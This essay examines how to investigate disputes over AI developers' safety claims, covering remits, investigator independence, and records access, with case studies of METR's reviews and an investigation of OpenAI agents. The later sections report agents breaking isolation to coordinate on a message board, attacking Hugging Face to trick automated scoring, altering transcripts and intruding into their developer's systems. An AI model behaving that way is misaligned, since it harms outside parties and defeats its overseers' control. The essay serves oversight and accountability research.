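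OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the testing, and could be carried out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR first received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of an earlier model, o4-mini. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve its account. METR states nearly all of this prominently, so a careful reader won't mistake the review for a general endorsement of the model.

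The review produced 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be an urgent recommendation that METR counts as only partly met; it considers the other five implemented. In one, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that mattered a great deal because it was the only one of four on which an earlier model, o3, had not beaten the experts' score. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models did, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. A broader review that spent less time on each test could easily have missed the problem.

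OpenAI partly met the recommendation to set out clear criteria for rating a model High. It first replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (limits fixed in advance) for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR had been asked to judge only whether the criteria were clear, not whether they were sound, so it could do little more than record its concern. Anyone investigating a disputed High rating would need those thresholds, so the remit should list them among the records.

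### Drafting the questions

A remit for a dispute over safety data should quote the disputed statement exactly, with its date and where it appeared. Five questions then cover most of what could be wrong with it:

1. Was the statement true? The investigators compare it with the original records.
2. Was it complete? They look for missing results or explanations that would have changed a reader's conclusion. This question would have caught the WMO graph even if every number in it was right.
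3. Who knew about the problem, and when? It is better to ask this than to concentrate on bad intentions, as Merck's special committee did over Vioxx.
4. What is the corrected figure? The investigators have to do the calculation again. Oxburgh's panel wrote that CRU's statistical methods "may not have been the best", but that it was unclear whether better ones would have changed the results much. Nobody had asked it to find out.
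5. Which decisions relied on the statement? An error of two percentage points may be harmless, or it may have kept a model just below a danger threshold when the company was deciding whether to release it.

The report needs to answer each question separately. "No evidence of deliberate malpractice" answers part of the third question, but many readers will take it as an answer to the first.

The remit should also define the period and records to be examined. The period should begin when the developer planned the test or wrote the rule in dispute, and end on the day the records were frozen, so that it includes any later corrections and deletions. The records should be everything on the custodian's inventory. The published CRU emails and documents were less than 0.3% of the files on the unit's backup server, and an unknown person had chosen them. A sample that the developer chooses has the opposite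 bias, in the developer's favour. If there is too much to read, the investigators should draw a random sample themselves and add any records the complainant names.

Investigators also need to be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected, as Russell could. Developers may reasonably fear that this will turn a dispute over one number into a search of the whole company. A workable limit is to let investigators follow any evidence that bears on the five questions, or that suggests the same people made similar misstatements elsewhere, and require the convening body's consent for anything further. If it refuses, the investigators should say so in their report. Narrowing the scope needs even more care. The Oxburgh panel's purpose seems to have shifted between UEA's announcements and the panel's report without public notice, and the UK Parliament summary attributes much of the later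 confusion to this. The convening body should immediately publish any change in writing, with a date and a reason.

Showing a draft of the terms to outsiders helps. Russell published a list of issues and invited comments, and his team reports that none of the submissions suggested the list was fundamentally misdirected. But Lord Lawson, who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank critical of CRU, told the Commons committee that the terms might be "a bit too CRU-centric" and should say more about dissenting scientists. When there are several inquiries, someone also has to assign each question to a named inquiry. Doing so might have prevented the gap over CRU's science.

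The main drawback of asking all five questions is that it takes longer. METR's review was useful partly because it was small enough to influence the tests before OpenAI released the model. If a convening body is in a hurry, it can ask for an early answer on whether the statement was true and allow more time for the other questions. That would be safer than dropping them, provided the early report lists the questions still unanswered.

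### Testing a draft on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Before signing a remit, the parties can test it by listing each way the allegation could be true and checking that the questions would reveal it. The best person to write the list is someone who believes the allegation, ideally the complainant. Oxburgh's remit would have failed this test because it missed an obvious possibility, that CRU's papers were careful but its graph for the public was not.

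The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a good case to practise on. The Midas Project charges that OpenAI released the model without required misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI says those safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy. A natural first draft of the remit would be "Did OpenAI comply with its Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex?" This would miss several versions of the charge, although it sounds fair and is easy to understand.

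| How the charge could be true | Records that would show it | Would the first draft reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The authors of the rule never meant autonomy to be a condition | Drafts of the framework and messages between its authors | Only if investigators question OpenAI's reading |
| OpenAI adopted its reading after learning that the model might rate High | Dated memos and drafts of the system card | Probably not |
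| Autonomy was a condition, and the model met it | Every autonomy test, and the notes of OpenAI's internal experts | Only if investigators recheck OpenAI's judgement |
| Staff used the model on a large scale before its release, without the safeguards | Internal usage logs and monitoring records | No, because the question is about the release |
| The system card left out evidence of autonomy | The full list of test runs | Probably not |

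The fourth possibility is the easiest to overlook. The rule covers large-scale internal use, which may well begin before a release, so an investigator who examined only the day of release could clear OpenAI without learning what happened in the weeks before.

A better draft would ask:

1. Was OpenAI right that its framework, as the company understood it before the dispute, did not require misalignment safeguards for this model, either in internal use or at release?
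2. Did the system card leave out any test result or expert opinion that would have changed a reader's view of the model's autonomy?
3. Who at OpenAI knew of a different reading of the rule, or of stronger evidence of autonomy, and when?
4. What should the card have said about the model's autonomy and its safeguards?
5. Which decisions relied on OpenAI's position, including the decisions to use the model internally, to release it, and to apply the same reading to later models?

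The period would run from the first draft of the rule to the day of the freeze. The records would include any internal thresholds OpenAI has for cyber capability or autonomy.

The answer to the fourth question probably wouldn't be a single number, because OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The investigators might give a range, or conclude that the tests could not show whether the model had long-range autonomy. That conclusion would be awkward for OpenAI, whose defence assumes that the model lacked it. The remit can leave out whether the framework is strict enough, which is a question of policy, and whether OpenAI broke California law, which a court would have to decide. The court could use the investigators' findings of fact.

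## Choosing investigators who are independent and competent

Investigators need the skill to test the data and no stake in the result. People with both are hard to find when the investigation concerns an AI developer, because people usually learn how these systems work by building them or by testing them with a developer's permission.

### Ties that can bend a finding

Ties to a party to the dispute mostly affect an investigator's small decisions, such as which records to open first, whether to accept an engineer's explanation, and when to stop looking. They rarely lead an investigator to lie.

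Pay is the most obvious tie to the company. An investigator who hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset the company, even if the fee for the current job is fixed. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

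Having worked for a company, or hoping to, can bias an investigator for or against it. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues or resent the managers, and someone who hopes to join the company will not want to embarrass its leaders. An investigator who owns shares has a direct interest in a favourable result, since a damaging report could delay a product or invite lawsuits. As Koivula and Tlaie point out, people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time, so they may still own them when they become assessors.

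An investigator's need for future access matters more in AI than in most fields. Organisations that study unreleased models need developers to keep providing them, so a developer can put pressure on them without making a threat, because it can choose a different evaluator next time. Friendships with company staff are harder to measure, but they make innocent explanations easier to believe, and an investigator who has them may have heard the company's side of the dispute long before the work begins.

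Finally, people who have publicly taken a position would lose face if they found the opposite. This bias can favour the complainant as easily as the company. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the UK's AISI criticised tests for "scheming" (a model secretly working against people's wishes). AISI thought that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and that researchers often exaggerated the results. If AISI is right, some evaluators tend to overstate the danger.

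### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether such ties change findings comes from factory pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, though they could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

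The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
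- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the technicians also made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants to see how truthful the audits were. Auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the technicians found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

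Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the trial. Earlier work by Max Bazerman and colleagues had suggested that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat result is more hopeful, because the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer controlled their income and someone might check their work.

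The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst polluters. The estimate of the fall in pollution is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extreme readings account for almost half of it. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

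Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of random assignment, pooled pay and backchecks, because they introduced all three together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

Several features of AI work limit the comparison. A second technician can check a pollution reading by repeating the measurement. An investigator can similarly check whether a safety score matches the logs, but no repeat measurement can settle whether OpenAI interpreted its own framework reasonably. Random assignment also needs many auditors with similar skills. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, but an AI evaluator who specialises in biology may know little about cyberattacks and so could not replace one who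 does. An auditor who upset one plant in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of others, while an AI evaluator has only a handful of leading developers to study and would still need access to their models even if paid from a common pool. Accuracy bonuses would also be hard to arrange for a one-off investigation.

### The C8 Science Panel

Opponents in a dispute can choose the investigators together. In 2004 the chemical company DuPont settled a lawsuit by residents of West Virginia and Ohio whose drinking water contained PFOA, also known as C8. The two sides agreed that three epidemiologists, rather than a jury, would weigh the evidence. According to the West Virginia Record, the panel had to decide whether it was more likely than not that exposure to PFOA was linked to serious disease. Its members had to be well qualified and independent.

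DuPont paid for the panel, which found probable links to serious diseases. Over 3,500 personal injury claims followed and ended in settlements of $670.7 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dupont case*. DuPont tried to dispute the panel's methods in court, but a federal judge ruled that it could not, because it had accepted the study's design in an earlier settlement and had "contractually agreed to a finding of general causation" (HarrisMartin's *C-8 MDL Court Says DuPont Can’t Challenge Protocols Used by Panel* (2015)).

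DuPont's funding probably did little harm because the company could not choose the members alone or discard findings it disliked. The plants in Gujarat could in effect do both by hiring a more lenient auditor. Joint selection also lets each side reject candidates who favor the other.

Joint selection has drawbacks. The residents could not sue over their health until the panel had reported. Joint selection also doesn't prevent later ties. One of the three epidemiologists later worked as a paid expert for the plaintiffs in another lawsuit over chemicals of this kind. There is no sign that the prospect of such work influenced the panel, but an agreement could have ruled it out for a few years. The larger difficulty is that a company needs a reason to agree. DuPont was settling a lawsuit, whereas the Midas Project has no comparable way to pressure OpenAI. A state attorney general might, and could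 make a jointly chosen panel a condition of a settlement.

### Stanford's inquiry into its president

Stanford University used a structure closer to the special committees that companies set up. In November 2022 its student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, reported allegations of manipulated images in papers co-authored by the university's president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne. The trustees took charge because university staff would have been investigating their own boss, according to the Stanford Board of Trustees' *Special Committee* (2023) page. They appointed five of their own members. In the board's announcement, its chair, Jerry Yang, praised Tessier-Lavigne's "integrity and honor" and said he was confident they would continue. Yang was one of the five, so the committee began with a member who had publicly praised the person under investigation.

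Another member, Felix Baker, had a hedge fund that owned $18 million of stock in Denali Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded. Baker stepped aside after The Stanford Daily asked the board about the stake. In its next statement, the board listed the other four members without mentioning him, and by mid-January it still had not said whether he had disclosed the stake before his appointment.

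The committee hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge, and his law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. Filip recruited five scientists from other institutions, including the Nobel laureate Randy Schekman and Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton, and interviewed each about conflicts of interest. Elisabeth Bik, a specialist in research misconduct who had found several of the suspect images, objected to lawyers choosing the experts and wanted image analysts on the panel. None of the five was known mainly for image analysis, but the review used forensic image specialists. The university paid for the review without a budget cap, and the committee says it placed no limits on what the scientists could consider.

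In July 2023, Filip and the scientists reported significant manipulation of data in at least four papers on which Tessier-Lavigne was the principal author, and concluded that he had repeatedly failed to correct the record. He resigned. According to Pleasanton Weekly, the investigators found no evidence that he had taken part in the misconduct or known of it when it happened.

So a committee with obvious ties had commissioned a damaging report. One likely reason is that the scientists had reputations outside Stanford to protect. Another is that much of the evidence was in published images, so Bik and others, who had already examined them, could have publicly contradicted a lenient panel. Investigators of a disputed system card would rarely face that risk, because outsiders cannot see the logs.

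The inquiry handled its witnesses less well. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sources refused to participate in Stanford investigation of president* (2023), two people with knowledge of events at Genentech, where Tessier-Lavigne had once run a laboratory, asked for anonymity but were not guaranteed it. One refused to be interviewed, and the other took part but withheld details for fear of retribution. Filip said he did not believe the policy had hampered access to sources, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts. The report also omitted an allegation of fraud in the Genentech laboratory that Yang had received by email in February. Both witnesses could have known about the allegation, but so could some people whom the investigators interviewed and never asked about it. All seven interviewees who spoke to the newspaper thought the panel had tried in good faith to hear their accounts.

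After the dismissals at OpenAI, many witnesses at AI developers would probably also ask for anonymity. A law firm hired by their employer would struggle to grant it, but investigators who answer to an outside body could keep a witness's name from the company. Anonymity cannot be absolute, because an accused person needs to be able to answer the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to use an anonymous account to locate documents and base the findings on those documents.

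### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

METR is an obvious candidate for investigating a disputed system card, and it has several of these ties. It discloses many of them itself, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. METR says its work on unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, though it accepts no other payment from AI companies. It works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

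METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also spent three years at OpenAI. She said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. A developer might therefore suspect that METR is hostile, while the developer's critics might suspect that it isn't independent. The effects of these ties don't necessarily cancel out, since nobody knows how strong each one is.

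Accenture's conflict of interest is more conventional. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR reported that the two companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases. Arthur Andersen also did other business with the client it was auditing, but there is no evidence that Accenture has overlooked anything.

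Replacing these evaluators would be hard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with AI companies during their careers. Money is also short. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model, and the White House accord did not settle who would pay them.

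### Weighing the remedies

Disclosing ties takes little effort, and critics will often find a hidden tie anyway, as they did with members of the Climatic Research Unit inquiries. But a reader who learns of a tie still can't tell how much it affected the finding. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. The nonprofit SecureBio, following this standard, disclosed that it had four business days to test the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra, although the standard says 20 are often necessary. The disclosure let readers give the results less weight, but it did not give SecureBio more time. In an investigation, the convening body should publish each candidate's ties before the appointment, so that both sides can object while it is still easy to choose someone else.

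Recusal suits ties particular to one investigator, such as Baker's interest in Denali. Anyone who owns shares in the developer or helped run the disputed test should not judge it. But banning everyone who had ever worked with a developer would exclude most of the people who understand the tests.

Developers could pay into a pooled fund in advance, with someone else choosing and paying the investigators. Investigators would then not depend on the company for pay, but they could still depend on it for future access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, with stricter independence rules at each level. They accept standard disclosures at the first level and require payment from someone other than the audited company only from the third, which they say is not yet feasible. Many of them work for evaluation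 organisations, so they know the practical obstacles but also have a stake in what counts as independent enough. Their gradual approach makes sense for routine audits but is less suitable when a company has been accused of misreporting, because it then has more to gain from a lenient investigator. A pooled fund would have to be large, because Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000.

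Fixed terms can protect investigators once they have started. The contract should set the fee and allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. It can also impose a waiting period before investigators take a job with the developer, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for moves in both directions. A long wait would put off some good candidates, because AI developers are among the main employers in the field. It would also help if the developer promised to keep providing models after a critical report. That promise would be hard to enforce, because the developer could easily find another reason to stop, so a legal right of access would be more reliable.

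Mixed panels bring together people with different ties, so one member may notice what another overlooks. They work badly if each side appoints its own advocate, because the chair then decides every contested point. The C8 method of choosing people both sides accept seems better. Members who still disagree should be free to publish a dissent.

Experts from other fields have fewer ties to AI developers. Bloomfield, for example, has worked on nuclear safety, and a statistician or forensic accountant could check whether a set of records is complete and the calculations are right. These experts might miss problems specific to AI, such as a model that behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. AI specialists can advise them without having a vote.

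For the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a convening body might sort the candidates like this:

| Candidate | Relevant skill | Main tie | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR researcher | Measuring how long models can work alone | Needs access to OpenAI's unreleased models | Adviser |
| Apollo or Irregular researcher | Tested this model | Would be judging their own work | Witness |
| Midas Project employee | Knows the charge in detail | Made the accusation | Complainant, who comments on the remit |
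| Former OpenAI employee | Knows the company's systems | Possible shares, loyalty or resentment | Witness |
| University AI researcher | Can read the logs and test code | Possible research funding or hopes of a job | Member, after checks |
| Nuclear safety assessor | Judging whether evidence supports a safety claim | Probably few | Member |
| Retired judge | Interpreting the framework's wording | Possible past clients or cases | Chair |

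A panel drawn only from the last three rows would have few ties, but it could easily misjudge whether the model had long-range autonomy, the hardest technical point in the case. It would need a specialist such as the METR researcher to explain the tests, and preferably a second who disagrees with the first.

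## Getting access to the developer's records

Investigators who have only a published system card can check its arithmetic and compare it with the developer's safety framework. To check anything else, they need records that the developer chooses to share or is legally required to hand over.

### Levels of access

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and describe how much access auditors need for each. Each level requires all the access of the level below and adds to it.

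| Level | Typical access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across several teams | Cherry-picked results; careless practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
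| 3, high | The model's internal workings; any process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Material misstatements; most concealment | Deception that relies on compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Logs that reveal tampering; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

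For a dispute over safety data, the biggest difference is between levels 1 and 2. At level 1, auditors can test the model themselves but mostly rely on the company's account of how it ran its own tests. At level 2, they read samples of the logs and repeat some of the company's evaluations, so they have a fair chance of noticing if it published only the flattering results. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be achievable by the middle of the year. They were much less certain about level 3 (possibly early 2027) and level 4 (possibly late 2027).

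These levels are meant for audits, which may cover a whole company. An investigation of a single charge can mix them, for example by taking every record of one test and none of any other. The charge also determines which kind of access is worth seeking. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, running the model would help investigators judge whether it had long-range autonomy, but it wouldn't help them learn when OpenAI settled on its reading of the framework. Decision records, available at level 2, might show this. If those records don't mention the question, investigators would need internal messages, which Brundage and colleagues include only at level 3. Settling a dispute over the wording of one rule can therefore require deeper access than testing what a model can do.

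Interviews help with almost any allegation, because staff can explain what the labels in a log mean. When METR reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted copies of the report and of a draft review of it by an internal team, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence. Other investigators should do the same, so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

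A developer may refuse some of the investigators' requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer cannot adequately justify a refusal, and that an independent mediator quickly resolve disagreements about access. Both measures would also suit an investigation, because without them a developer can be better off withholding a damaging record than handing it over.

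### METR's proposal for incident investigations

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, METR published its own view of what investigators should ask and see. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR wanted AI companies to log every incident in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. METR had documented 44 such incidents at major developers in a report that May.

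Under the proposal, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause by asking whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

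METR thought investigators would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. It also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed, which would require retraining at least part of the model. METR accepted that all this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

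### The terms at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board during a test of their hacking skills, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

On 29 July, the day after METR's proposal appeared, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that the two sides had agreed on:

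1. Which models were involved, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

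OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that later hosted the message board, and that the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model that accounted for roughly 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and encrypted it, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

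METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they mention in the text.

The agreed scope covered much of the first half of METR's proposal and almost none of the second.

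| METR's proposal | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Models and conditions | Included |
| Agents' reasoning | Included |
| Concealment and collusion | Included |
| Safeguards | Effectiveness excluded |
| Willingness to do something worse | Excluded |
| Origins of the behaviour in training | Excluded |
| Whether the planned fixes would work | Excluded |
| Running all the models involved | Not the main one |
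| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers |

The investigators also could not consider whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, which METR had wanted to know. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, on the test, which was a reasonable request. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and they found that agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. But this explains only part of the behaviour. Without studying the training, nobody could say why these models responded to an impossible task by attacking another company.

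The investigators also did not check OpenAI's public account. They did not see the company's own report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. None of the seven questions was about what OpenAI's staff or executives had known. The investigation was therefore closer to an accident inquiry than to a test of disputed safety data, although such a test would need many of the same records.

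### What the access made possible

The raw transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder's July article, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. They also found that the agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Both findings would be very hard to reach from a log of network traffic, which records an agent's actions but not its reasons.

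The investigators' account improved as they got more data. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing an attack but a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of it. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out gaps like this, and OpenAI invited them back. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen simply because the agent had interacted with the main message board during the incident. The investigators could then estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began quickly joined the attack.

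They also tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some transcripts had parts missing, so the set probably contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The same method would work in a dispute over a system card, with a random sample of jobs from the computing log in place of the messages.

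This method catches accidental gaps better than deliberate ones, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, and OpenAI said it had not. For stronger assurance, the investigators would have needed to extract the records themselves or compare them with copies outside OpenAI's control.

### The authors' own limits

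The three investigators had six days to analyze over a thousand transcripts. Most were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The investigators could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and tried to check the results by hand. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow.

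Wijk and colleagues report that one agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, and it replied that the summary might have overstated the problem.

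GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They still thought they could not have done the work in time without AI, which seems right given the volume of material. Using another developer's model might have reduced the risk of bias, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor. Running an openly available model on OpenAI's computers could have avoided that problem, at least for checking a sample.

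The agents had altered small parts of some transcripts in the records, and the investigators could not rule out other changes they had missed. The agents had also communicated in places the data did not cover, though the investigators believed this was a small share of the total.

### Critics and defenders

Many critics respected the investigators but objected to OpenAI's terms. They thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. The period under investigation excluded similar message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Critics objected especially to the second omission, because the agents' takeover of parts of their developer's infrastructure was arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. Some thought the investigators should have publicly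 withdrawn when they couldn't get important records.

Critics also objected to calling the investigation "independent". OpenAI chose whom to invite, set the dates, supplied the data and computing power, and could redact the report. If it disliked the result, it could invite someone else after the next incident, or nobody. The critics argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without giving up control. They wanted a law requiring developers to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after serious incidents.

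Wijk and colleagues reply to some of this in the report. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and say the company provided more data when asked, while it was in the middle of its own investigation. They acknowledge that METR's need for good relations with developers, and their own wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

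Few investigators admit this much about the pressure on them. The admission makes the report more credible because it shows that the investigators weren't hiding the problem, but it also raises doubts because readers can't tell which passages the pressure affected. The findings about what the agents did are the most trustworthy, because they rest on a large set of raw records that the investigators had tested for completeness. The critics are right that the report can't support any conclusion about OpenAI's safeguards, its management or the cause of the behaviour, and the investigators don't claim that it can.

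The extra visits also show that access can improve when investigators document what is missing. This worked because OpenAI was willing to provide more access, and a company accused of misreporting may be less willing. An agreement for a contested investigation should therefore give investigators the right to return and request more.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Outside academics had already tried a similar arrangement on a larger scale with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to study how its platforms affected people during the 2020 US election. Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over the content of their papers. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, so the academics relied on them to explain what it contained and how the platforms worked.

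Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission*, published in *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Outsiders did not know enough about Meta's systems to ask about everything that mattered, and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them.

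A dispute in 2024 showed why this mattered. In one of the studies, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People with the algorithmic feed saw less content from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. They argued that these changes had made the algorithmic feed look better than it would at other times, and that the paper had not accounted for them.

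The criticism concerned what readers could conclude about the algorithm in normal use, and did not show that the academics had measured anything wrongly. It resembles a charge of selective reporting, even if nobody intended to mislead. Investigators at an AI developer could face the same problem if the company changed a safety filter or a scoring program halfway through a test. They should ask for a dated list of every change to the model, its safeguards and the test during the period, including changes staff consider irrelevant.

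The academics in the Meta case had far more time and stronger publication rights than Wijk and colleagues, but they could not work with the raw data themselves. Both groups could use only what the company provided.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and negotiations over the terms followed. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, fearing the disclosure of trade secrets.

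On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms for giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to its systems. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

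METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's middle tier is for evaluators who receive less information but can still publish without its approval. The bottom tier is for narrow reviews, which evaluators can publish only with Anthropic's approval. SecureBio is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

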